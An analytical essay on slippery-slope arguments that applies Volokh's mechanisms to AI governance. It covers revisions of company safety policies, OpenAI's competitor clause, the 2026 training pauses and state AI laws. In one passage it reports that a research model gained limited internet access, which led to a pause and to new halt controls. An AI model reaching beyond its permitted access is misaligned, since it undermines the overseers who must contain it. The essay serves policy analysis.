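Allowing one step can make the next one cheaper. Volokh imagines a city deciding whether to put video cameras on its street lamps. In his example, 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition or permanent archives, and 60% want cameras with both. But 30% of the voters in each of the last two groups think any cameras would cost too much. If someone proposed cameras with both features at the start, the proposal would get 42% of the vote and fail. A proposal for cameras without them would get 56% and pass. Once the city has paid for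 the cameras, the objection about cost disappears, and a proposal to add both features gets 60%, although nobody has changed their mind about surveillance.

One step can make the next easier to carry out even when it doesn't save money. With a gun register, the police know which homes to search, and a judge may also have grounds to issue the warrants. Volokh thinks these are the only fairly plausible ways registration could lead to confiscation. Confiscation did follow registration in England, New York City and Australia, but he concedes that nobody can be sure registration helped cause it.

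A weak law can also create demand for a stronger one, an effect Volokh calls enforcement need. If people openly ignore a ban on marijuana, some voters who opposed the ban will want the police to enforce it strictly, because they think contempt for the law is worse than a slightly unwise law. *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, the blog where Volokh later serialized his article, gives the example of William Howard Taft. Taft opposed Prohibition before its enactment because he thought a national ban would be difficult or impossible to enforce. Once it was law, he was willing to uphold harsh enforcement, including warrantless wiretaps.

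Most people who talk about slippery slopes have changed attitudes in mind. People who lack the time to study a question often treat the law as evidence of what is right. In 1979 the US Supreme Court ruled that police did not need a warrant to record the telephone numbers a person dialed. When Congress debated similar tracking of internet use in 2001, most people on both sides assumed the telephone ruling was correct and argued only about how far the comparison held. One of the Court's reasons had been that customers knew the telephone company kept such records, partly because long-distance calls appeared on their bills. This reason did not apply to the internet, but by 2001 people had largely forgotten it.

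A first step can also make the second look moderate. In an experiment Volokh describes, people choosing between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one split evenly. When the experimenters added an expensive camera, more than two and a half times as many people chose the mid-priced one as the cheap one. Similarly, after voters adopt A, the old status quo may drop out of the discussion while a more extreme option enters it, so B becomes the compromise. People may also misjudge how well A worked. If an AI company's research speeds up after it lets a coding agent run experiments, its managers may credit the agent and give it more authority, even if the cause was a delivery of new chips.

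People can tolerate small changes without changing their opinions. Few people will spend an evening studying a ban on .50-caliber rifles, which hardly anyone owns, and those who fight it look like extremists. The sixth or seventh such law gets even less attention, because journalists prefer something new. This helps only those small changes that have committed supporters or the backing of institutions that people trust.

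A first step can shift political power by changing how many people belong to each group of voters. Volokh supposes that half of all voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80% to 20%, while the other half favor it by 75% to 25%. The ban loses, with 47.5% of the vote. Legislators then require new buyers to take costly safety training, and over the years gun owners fall to 40% of voters. If neither group changes its views, the ban now wins with 53%.

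Political momentum works through a group's reputation for power. Legislators can only guess how many votes they would lose by defying a lobby, so they look at its recent record. In 1991 the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun control measure that the National Rifle Association (NRA) opposed. Charles Schumer, then a representative, announced that the NRA's "stranglehold" on Congress was broken. Legislators who believed him had less reason to fear voting for the next gun law, whether or not the NRA had become weaker.

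Volokh mostly uses invented numbers and plausible stories, so his examples show what could happen but not how often. A first step can also make the next one less likely. A modest gun law may satisfy the public, and blocking it may anger people into demanding a total ban. Volokh did not look closely at decisions by executives, but some of his mechanisms apply easily to an AI company. If the company builds software to supervise its coding agent's experiments, it costs less to let the agent run more of them. Each new permission may also be too small for the board to discuss. The mechanisms that depend on voting apply only if several people or groups share the decision.

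### A vote on large training runs

Suppose 100 voters have to choose among three policies for AI companies: no rule (0), registration (A), and licensing (B). Registration means companies must tell the government before they start a large training run, and licensing means they need its permission.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | No rule (0) | Licensing (B) | Registration (A) |
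| 25 | Registration (A) | No rule (0) | Licensing (B) |
| 45 | Licensing (B) | Registration (A) | No rule (0) |

If someone proposes licensing at the start, the voters reject it in favor of no rule by 55 votes to 45. But if someone proposes registration first, they adopt it over no rule by 70 to 30, and then replace registration with licensing by 75 to 25.

This is possible because of the thirty, who want no rule but think registration by itself is useless paperwork and that the government should act on any information it collects. Volokh calls such preferences multi-peaked, because these voters like both extremes better than the middle. A sense of fairness can have the same effect. For example, some people oppose school vouchers but, if vouchers exist, would rather let parents use them at any private school than exclude the religious ones.

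If the thirty had ranked registration second and licensing last, the twenty-five could safely vote for registration. They could join the forty-five to adopt it and then the thirty to keep it, by 55 to 45. With the preferences in the table, however, the twenty-five should vote against registration even though it is their first choice. Their votes would defeat it by 55 to 45 and leave them with their second choice, whereas adopting it would lead to licensing, their last.

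Licensing might not last in this example, because it still loses to no rule by 55 to 45. Voters could repeal it, adopt registration again, and repeat the cycle. But Rizzo and Whitman point out that reversing a policy is often harder than adopting it. Requiring more than a bare majority has the same effect. If every change in the law needs 60 votes, registration and licensing still pass in turn, but repeal fails with 55.

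In Rizzo and Whitman's example, voters first adopt more generous welfare and then restrict immigration, although 98% of them prefer the original situation to the two policies together. This result could last only if repeal were nearly impossible.

The twenty-five also cannot be sure how others will vote. Suppose one of them puts the gain from registration, compared with no rule, at 1 and the loss from licensing at 2. Let p be the probability that licensing follows registration, and assume that it cannot happen otherwise. Registration is then worth supporting if

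(1 − p) × 1 > p × 2

which is true if p is less than one third. A reliable poll of the thirty could therefore change this voter's decision.

### The lost compromise

If the twenty-five protect themselves by refusing to support registration, the country gets no rule, although 70 of the 100 voters would have preferred registration. Volokh calls this loss the "slippery slope inefficiency". The forty-five suffer most, because they get their last choice when they could have had their second. They would promise to stop at registration, but the others have no reason to believe them, because once registration passed, the forty-five would still want licensing and would have the votes of the thirty to get it.

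People who want A can therefore benefit from a firm barrier against B. Volokh suggests that a constitutional right to own guns could make registration easier to pass, because some gun owners would no longer fear confiscation. The city could make its cameras less likely to lead to face recognition by buying ones that do not work with the software. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* proposes pairing a new restriction with the relaxation of an old one, so that neither side appears to be winning. That may prevent momentum, but it would not help in the vote on training runs, where the thirty switch sides because of what they already want, not because one side looks strong.

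Real voters rarely know how the other groups rank the options. Volokh describes a shortcut he calls the ad hominem heuristic, which is to oppose even a modest proposal if its sponsors are known to want a more radical one. He thinks this can be sensible for people with little time, though it makes debate nastier and tempts advocates to hide their aims. Here, the sponsors of registration want licensing, so the shortcut would lead the twenty-five to oppose registration, which is the right choice. But it would lead them to do the same if the thirty ranked licensing last, and they would then give up registration needlessly. To avoid that mistake, they need to know what the thirty would do, which they can't infer from the sponsors' wishes.

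### When one justification covers the next case

Rizzo and Whitman argue that people justify a decision with a rule, and the rule with a theory about what matters. The theory usually covers more cases than the decision did, so people who accept it become more likely to accept the next decision too.

A federal appeals court reasoned this way when it struck down an ordinance that the village of Skokie, Illinois, had used to try to stop a Nazi demonstration. The court argued that if the "psychic trauma" of Holocaust survivors justified an exception to free speech, the same reasoning might justify further exceptions for speech that caused anger, unrest or mere dispute.

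Precedent can also move decisions across a vague boundary, which vagueness alone would not do. Rizzo and Whitman imagine cases on a scale from 0, the clearest case for refusing something, to 1, the clearest case for allowing it. A court treats two cases as similar if they differ by less than 0.1. It allows a case at 0.95, then a similar one at 0.90, then one at 0.85. After 17 steps it allows a case at 0.10, which it should plainly have refused. The outcome depends on which cases come first. If the court had begun by refusing cases near 0, its refusals could have spread up the scale in the same way.

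Compassion can also start a slippery slope. A judge may want to release a sympathetic person from a foolish contract but worry about looking like a renegade. At first only the most compassionate judges make exceptions. Each exception gives more cautious judges something to cite, until courts enforce contracts less strictly than almost any judge wanted at the outset. The same could happen with safety tests at an AI company, because each manager who waives a test makes it easier for later managers to defend doing the same.

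An unusually clear example is the Vermont Supreme Court's ruling in *Baker v. State* that same-sex couples must receive all or most of the rights of married couples. The court's reasoning cited the state's earlier laws on hate crimes, discrimination and adoption by same-sex couples. Before the ruling, people had dismissed as "arrant nonsense" the claim that hate crime laws would lead to acceptance of same-sex marriage. Volokh acknowledges that the court might have reached the same result without the earlier laws, and that many people think the result was good. But the judges at least considered those laws a persuasive reason for the ruling.

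According to Rizzo and Whitman, slippery slopes are more likely when decision makers hold different theories, when the theory they share is vague, and when they lack the facts to apply it. All three conditions hold in AI safety. Developers and regulators disagree about which risks matter most, "acceptable risk" is vague, and even a precise limit of one in ten million per year is hard to apply because nobody can measure a probability that small for a new model.

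### Moving the boundary of a category

In their second experiment, Corner and colleagues tested whether accepting a borderline case makes people accept the next one. They gave 60 students a fictional dispute about land in Finland. The government protected areas with an "unusually high number of large animal species", and a housing association was unhappy because nobody could build on protected land. Areas with 224 and 259 species qualified for protection, while areas with 114 and 149 did not. Another area had 194 species for some students and 218 for others.

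Half of the students learned that this area also qualified, and then had to classify a new one with 179 species. When the accepted area had 194 species, 11 of 15 students said the new area qualified too, compared with none of 15 when it had 218. This is probably because 179 is closer to 194 than to 149, the highest number that had failed to qualify, but closer to 149 than to 218.

The other half read a slippery slope argument in which the housing association did not much mind protecting the further area but warned that this would lead to protection for the area with 179 species. Students found the warning more convincing when the further area had 194 species (an average rating of 4) than when it had 218 (2.6). They were thus more persuaded in the condition where their fellow students actually extended the category.

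This is good evidence for a single step, though the groups were small and the students had nothing at stake. It does not show that a category will keep expanding. Suppose people place the boundary halfway between the lowest accepted number and the highest rejected one. If they have rejected 149, accepting 194 puts the boundary at 171.5, and then accepting 179 lowers it to 164. Accepting more borderline cases could move the boundary closer to 149 but never below it, unless somebody reversed the earlier refusal. On this assumption, clear refusals limit how far the category can spread.

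### Princeton's smoking rules

Volokh ends his article with two newspaper quotations about Princeton, New Jersey. In September 1993, during a debate over cigarette vending machines, the vice chairwoman of the local health commission said that there was no "slippery slope" toward a total ban on smoking in public places. She said the commission was mainly concerned about minors using the machines. In June 2000 the same commission banned smoking in almost all indoor public places. The only exceptions were homes, tobacco shops and hotel rooms with separate ventilation, according to Feinberg (2000), the judge who heard the challenge to the ban in *LDM, Inc. v. Princeton Reg. Health Comm*.

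The prediction was wrong, but the rules on vending machines may not have caused the ban. Concern about the health effects of smoking could have produced both, and the ordinance relied mainly on the dangers of secondhand smoke. NJ GASP, a tobacco control group, reports that the tobacco industry sued eleven New Jersey municipalities over bans on vending machines, and that Princeton's indoor ban was the first comprehensive one in the state. Other towns had therefore banned vending machines without adopting a comprehensive indoor smoking ban, although state law was also an obstacle. Feinberg struck down Princeton's ordinance because state law did not allow towns to adopt stricter rules of their own.

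Later events are better evidence of momentum, but still not conclusive. The Daily Princetonian's *Passage of statewide law unlikely, say both sides of smoking-ban debate* (2000) reported that neither supporters nor opponents expected the state to let towns impose such bans soon. In January 2006 the legislature went further and banned smoking in indoor public places statewide. The Packet's *Law’s passage brings pride to Princeton* (2006), a local editorial, credited the commission with starting the movement.

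Since the ordinance never took effect, it cannot have made a state ban cheaper or shown that a ban worked. It could still have changed attitudes or encouraged campaigners. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June* cites smoking bans as a classic example of laws that strengthen a norm even when the authorities rarely enforce them. But New Jersey was the eleventh state with such a ban, so it might well have adopted one without Princeton. The state law exempted casino floors, and The Packet immediately called for an end to that exemption. Princeton later raised the age for buying tobacco to 21, but Associated Press (2015) reported that six other New Jersey towns had already done so.

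### Assisted dying

Opponents of assisted dying fear that it will spread in two ways, from patients who are about to die to people with other conditions, and from patients who ask to die to patients who do not.

Canada is the clearest example of the first. Its 2016 law covered only people whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable. In 2019 a Quebec court held that this restriction violated the constitutional rights of people who were suffering but not close to death, and in 2021 Parliament removed it. This resembles Volokh's example of school vouchers, where a limited policy comes to seem unfair to those it leaves out. Belgium likewise extended its 2002 law to some terminally ill children in 2014. Oregon has relaxed its rules on waiting periods and residency, but it has required a terminal illness and a life expectancy of no more than six months since its law took effect in 1997.

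There is much less evidence of the second slide. The Netherlands legalized euthanasia in 2002, but in national surveys of Dutch doctors, the share of all deaths in which a doctor ended a patient's life without an explicit request fell from about 0.8% in 1990 to about 0.2% in 2010. These surveys depend on doctors answering honestly, and they don't show the rate before the practice began, because Dutch courts tolerated euthanasia long before 1990. Still, a slide toward killing without consent should have made the figure rise.

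The prediction that eligibility would expand was right in Canada, but it counts against the first law only if the expansion was wrong.

### The 14-day limit

In 1984 a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended allowing research on human embryos, but only for the first 14 days after fertilization. Parliament wrote the limit into law in 1990, and several other countries adopted it. Parliament kept the 14-day limit even when it permitted more kinds of research in 2001 and the creation of babies with DNA from three people in 2015. A critic could have predicted otherwise, because development is gradual and scientists might soon have asked for a fifteenth day and then a sixteenth.

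The long survival of the 14-day limit on human embryo research is weaker evidence than it seems that arbitrary lines can hold. The limit faced little pressure in its first quarter century because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for 14 days, so scientists had little to gain from a longer limit. In 2016 two research groups kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Calls to extend it soon became more frequent, and in 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed longer experiments from its list of prohibited research. The case still refutes the claim that an arbitrary line on a continuum must give way quickly.

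### Why such cases cannot give a base rate

Counting well-known examples will not show how often a first step of a given kind leads to the feared outcome, because people notice and remember slides more than cases where nothing happened. Princeton's denial, for example, is famous among scholars of slippery slopes because it turned out to be false, and Volokh would have had little reason to quote it if it had been correct.

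The distortion can be large. Suppose 1,000 towns take some first step and 50 of them go on to the last. An author who finds all 50, but only 10 of the 950 towns that stopped, will conclude that 83% of towns reach the last step, when the true figure is 5%. Someone who collects failed predictions will underestimate the rate instead.

Successful warnings also distort the count. Rizzo and Whitman note that people who believe a slippery slope argument may refuse the first step, so the slide never happens. The most dangerous first steps could therefore be missing from the record, which would make slopes look safer than they are. A warning can also make people who have taken the first step more careful about the second.

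Even an accurate base rate would not measure how much the first step raises the chance of the later outcome. If 5% of the towns that take the first step reach that outcome, but 4% of the towns that refuse it do too, taking the step adds only one percentage point. Volokh called for case studies of slippery slopes that seemed plausible, including those where the later steps did not follow as well as those where they did. A better study of Princeton's slope would start with every New Jersey town that banned cigarette vending machines, count how many tried to ban indoor smoking within ten years, and compare them with similar towns that had not banned the machines. It would also have to account for the possibility that the towns with bans were already more hostile to tobacco. For AI, there are still too few comparable first steps for such a count, so a critic has to rely on evidence that a particular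 mechanism is at work.

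## One-way changes in company commitments and AI law

AI companies' safety policies and the laws on AI are too few to supply a base rate, but they have dated versions, so anyone can check whether one change helped to bring about the next. People who fear a slide often call such a series a ratchet, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way because a catch keeps it from turning back. The name fits if three things are true:

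1. The changes go in one direction.
2. Each change makes the next one more likely.
3. Undoing a change costs more than making it did.

The first condition proves little by itself. Suppose companies revise their rules for unrelated reasons, and each revision is as likely to loosen the rules as to tighten them. Any one company has a 6% chance that its first five revisions all go in the same direction, and there is a 48% chance that this happens to at least one company out of ten. A common cause can also produce a run of changes in one direction. Growing competition might lead a company to loosen its rules five times even if no revision affected any other, and in that case refusing the first would not prevent the fifth. The third condition matters because people have little reason to refuse a change in advance if they can easily undo it later.

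### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American levels for handling dangerous germs, with stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic promised to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could scale them faster than it could provide the safeguards for the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this promise perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

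Other provisions of the 2023 policy made the promise harder to abandon. Anthropic committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it ruled out the marginal risk argument that it now allows itself. To avoid a "race to the bottom", it would ignore competitors' language models when judging how much danger its own models added. It foresaw a "substantial loosening" of the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe.

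The company has revised the policy many times since. The table leaves out versions 3.1 and 3.3, which mostly clarified or adjusted definitions.

| Version | What became looser | What became stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Six months instead of three between regular tests; no fixed sixfold buffer | A new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | A new threshold for help to state weapons programs |
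| 2.2, May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders no longer covered by the security standard for level 3 | Nothing |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause regardless of competitors | Regular Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Fully unredacted reports for at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | A duty to disclose that a public report has redactions |

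Some of the looser rules came just after the stricter ones had become inconvenient. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and the new version of its policy extended the deadline to six months. The company said the short deadline had made its teams test often rather than well. That is a sensible reason, but if a company relaxes every rule it fails to meet, its rules will end up requiring only what its staff already do.

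Anthropic made the May 2025 change in the same month that it first activated its level 3 safeguards. It argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one by tricking the model into ignoring its safeguards than through theft by an employee. That version kept the central promise that Anthropic would restrict both deployment and further scaling if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate.

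### Why Anthropic withdrew it

In February 2026, Anthropic said it was withdrawing the promise mainly because of a collective action problem. It argued that the overall danger from AI depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

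In a separate explanation, Anthropic said its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing did not show that they were dangerous either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the evidence was too uncertain to persuade them. The political climate had also turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to implement some later safeguards alone. The research organization RAND says nobody can yet protect a model against the most capable states' top-priority operations, and that doing so will probably require help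 from national security agencies.

Anthropic says it could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Instead, it published recommendations for the whole industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone. It still promises to delay development until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it is clearly ahead of everyone else in building a highly capable model. It also promises to match its competitors' protections, delaying if necessary, when it has strong evidence that *all* the competitors close to building such a model have adequate protections. This second condition is hard to meet because it covers every such competitor. If there are four, and each independently has an 80% chance of having adequate protections, the chance that all four do is 41%.

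According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A company that wants to go faster has an interest in blaming its competitors, but people with less to gain from that excuse describe the same pressure. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

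According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Their complaint has force because Anthropic already expected in 2023 that competitors would release dangerous models, which is why it wrote the footnote about a race to the bottom. A promise to stop whatever others do is useful mainly when others do not stop. In the company's favor, it had always said that the policy would change, and it followed the published procedure for changing it. It also withdrew the promise openly, before the promise forced it to stop, but people who had relied on the promise still lost it.

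Anthropic's revisions do not meet the first condition for a ratchet, because several of them tightened the policy. The pause promise lasted through three revisions and then disappeared in one, so the change happened abruptly rather than gradually. After February the wording became a little firmer. In April, Anthropic stated that it was free to pause whenever it saw fit, and by July it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy did not require it.

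There is also little evidence that the earlier revisions led to the withdrawal. Anthropic's stated reasons were that competitors had become faster and governments less interested in safety, and testing every six months instead of every three caused neither. The March 2025 revision may be an exception. Anthropic had originally promised to define the tests for each level before it built models of the level below. If it had kept that promise, it would have had to withdraw from a definite requirement in 2026, which is harder to do in public than withdrawing from one that had never been written.

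The third condition is partly met. Formally, restoring the promise would be as easy as removing it was. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy would propose the change, and the board would approve it after consulting the Trust. But people who have seen the company withdraw a promise under pressure will trust the restored one less. Other companies may also drop their own promises. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. This would be a real driver if other companies did drop promises they would otherwise have kept.

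### OpenAI's clause about competitors

Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI rated its models Low, Medium, High or Critical for each kind of risk. The April 2025 version kept only High and Critical. That probably mattered little, because OpenAI could already release models rated Low or Medium. OpenAI still promised not to deploy a High model until it had sufficiently reduced the risks, and to have safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

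Other changes mattered more. OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a separate category, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism that testing models for their ability to spread disinformation had gone from mandatory to voluntary. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the new version "isn't much of a commitment", partly because OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity less than a year and a half later.

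The 2025 version also contains the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. Fortune reported that this clause also drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce existential risks. The clause is unusual because it states the pressure that could lead the company to change its safeguards, which critics usually have to infer.

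Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 100, OpenAI is at 80, and a competitor releases a dangerous model at 50. Under such a clause, OpenAI may drop to 60 but not to 50, because it requires itself to stay more protective than the competitor. Other companies with the same clause may do likewise, so one careless release can lower safeguards across the industry. But these companies must all stay above 50, and the competitor has no company with weaker safeguards to follow. Safeguards would fall below 50 only if the competitor lowered its own again for some other reason.

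If the competitor withdraws its model, none of the four conditions attached to the clause requires OpenAI to return to 80. A rule making adjusted safeguards expire after six months unless OpenAI justifies them again would fix this.

Competition can also tighten commitments. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and costs no more to adopt. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this kind of pressure a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies become much more interested in a practice after a few recruits have mentioned it.

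Anthropic's best example of its influence on other companies is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy. The timing is consistent with that influence, but the British government was urging companies to adopt such policies during the same months. That pressure may have led all three companies to adopt them, and Anthropic's policy may have influenced only what the others wrote.

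### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down alone in 2026, so competition does not make it impossible for a company to do so. In August, Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* reported that OpenAI was pausing some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Both of OpenAI's pauses ended on time or nearly so, but its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes controls that stayed in place afterward. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

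Safety problems drove the tightening in these cases. Anthropic acted without such a problem, according to Amodei's essay of November 30. It decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than the company had, and delayed the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary and had also paused model launches. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones.

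Readers disagreed about how much the delay mattered. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one person asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and needed its computers for the next stage anyway. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement to hide that it was racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle.

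Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will have much less effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Its model, described by Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median estimates:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
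| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting 60–90 days, as Amodei proposes for a future law | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |

Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. Even if the true figure were a week, five of the six weeks would make no difference, because only the pretraining run stops. Researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime, so the run starts later but with a better recipe. The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model and slows the feedback from one model to the next.

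Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their results don't independently confirm its estimates. All of these forecasts also depend on assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, which METR's investigation at Anthropic showed is difficult to measure even from inside the company.

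Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day offer almost absurdly small. He compares AI companies to a driver going 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85. The comparison is fair if the only purpose is to buy time. But Anthropic gave another purpose for the six weeks, which was to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) and improve its alignment. Six weeks of security work could be very valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later than otherwise.

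The pauses refute a strict version of the argument from competition, that no company can hold back unless its rivals do too. They are weaker evidence that a company would accept a restraint that put it at a large disadvantage. If the forecasters are right, delaying the run barely weakened Anthropic's position in the race, although pausing its launches may have cost it sales. Anthropic also did not restore its 2023 promise. Amodei writes that he hopes to formalize the new steps over time, but he still considers stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". In 2026 Anthropic therefore began to act more cautiously than its binding commitments required, but it can reverse this more easily than a commitment because it would not have to announce a change of policy.

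### Three state laws

Voluntary promises also helped to produce law. Anthropic says that the principles behind the companies' frameworks informed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. GovAI calls the frameworks a foundation for all three. The promises plausibly worked in a way Volokh described, where one step makes the next easier. Legislators could require companies to do what the largest ones already did, and those companies had less reason to oppose it.

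American state laws then became stricter in some respects. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protects whistleblowers, and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours to report such an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

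Legislators had sought stricter requirements before SB 53 became law, even though the laws passed in an order that looks like a ratchet: first publication, then faster reporting, then audits. California's legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. SB 53 therefore cannot have created the demand for either bill.

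Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators brought it closer to California's AI law, and the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. The California law probably made it easier for her to sign, since companies would already be complying with similar rules, but it also gave opponents a milder text to point to. The first law therefore probably made the second more likely, but it also made it less strict, whereas people who fear a slide predict that each law will lead to a stricter one.

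Illinois is a better candidate for a slippery slope. Two laws already required frameworks and incident reports, so legislators there could treat those duties as settled and concentrate on audits. But they might equally have wanted audits anyway, as California's legislators did in 2024. To find out, we would need to know whether the earlier laws led people who had opposed audits to support them.

A legal duty can also slow a slide toward weaker commitments. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for legal obligations and its Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that it says "go beyond current legal requirements". OpenAI can loosen the Preparedness Framework on its own, but only legislators can remove its legal duties. However, these laws mostly require developers to have and publish a framework and let them decide how strict it should be, so they would not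 have stopped Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause.

### Attempts to loosen the law

Governments have also tried to weaken or delay AI laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Colorado postponed its own AI law from February to June 2026, before it had taken effect. In both cases companies pushed for delay, saying they were not ready, and in Europe late technical standards added to the pressure. When a law takes effect years after its adoption, opponents have a second chance to fight it, with a clearer idea of its costs.

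In the United States, a single federal law could override all state AI laws at once. The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, and the dispute over whether to override them continued through 2026. According to Lotz, Amodei argues that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

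Emergency restrictions can end quickly too. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and also restricted OpenAI's, in an episode that lasted about three weeks. The government did not go on to block all models, although it had just shown that it could block one.

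AI law as a whole fails the first condition because it has moved both ways within two years. The evidence on the third condition is mixed. Repealing a state law takes about as many votes as passing it, but someone has to push for repeal, and companies that have already paid to comply may not. The Senate vote shows how hard it can be to undo such laws from outside the state. But senators rejected only that form of override, and their vote doesn't show that they would support stricter laws.

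### From disclosure to a ban

Opponents of regulation fear that modest rules lead to bans, surveillance and stagnation. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is a concrete example of the kind of ban they fear. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November 2026 in an article titled *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*.

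The objection in that title is not a slippery slope argument, because if the bill already covers today's systems, the harm follows without any further steps. Critics can make their case by comparing the listed traits with existing products. But the objection raises a problem that a slippery slope argument could use. Nobody can safely build a superintelligent system to see whether it breaks the law, so a ban has to cover traits that appear earlier, and useful systems are likely to share those traits.

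The programmer Jeremy Howard supplied another part of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). A developer cannot guarantee that a general-purpose model will be used safely, any more than the maker of a computer can. Rules meant to make the models themselves safe therefore tend to become rules about who may build and hold them. Howard warned that strict licensing and surveillance would then concentrate power in the few organizations still allowed to have full access. Put together, these points give a stronger argument than Andreessen's claim that any restriction inevitably leads to more:

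1. Legislators require AI companies to disclose risks and incidents.
2. The disclosures alarm the public, which demands limits on what companies may build.
3. To stop dangerous systems in time, the limits have to cover traits that useful systems share.
4. Companies could break the limits in private, so officials have to monitor computing.
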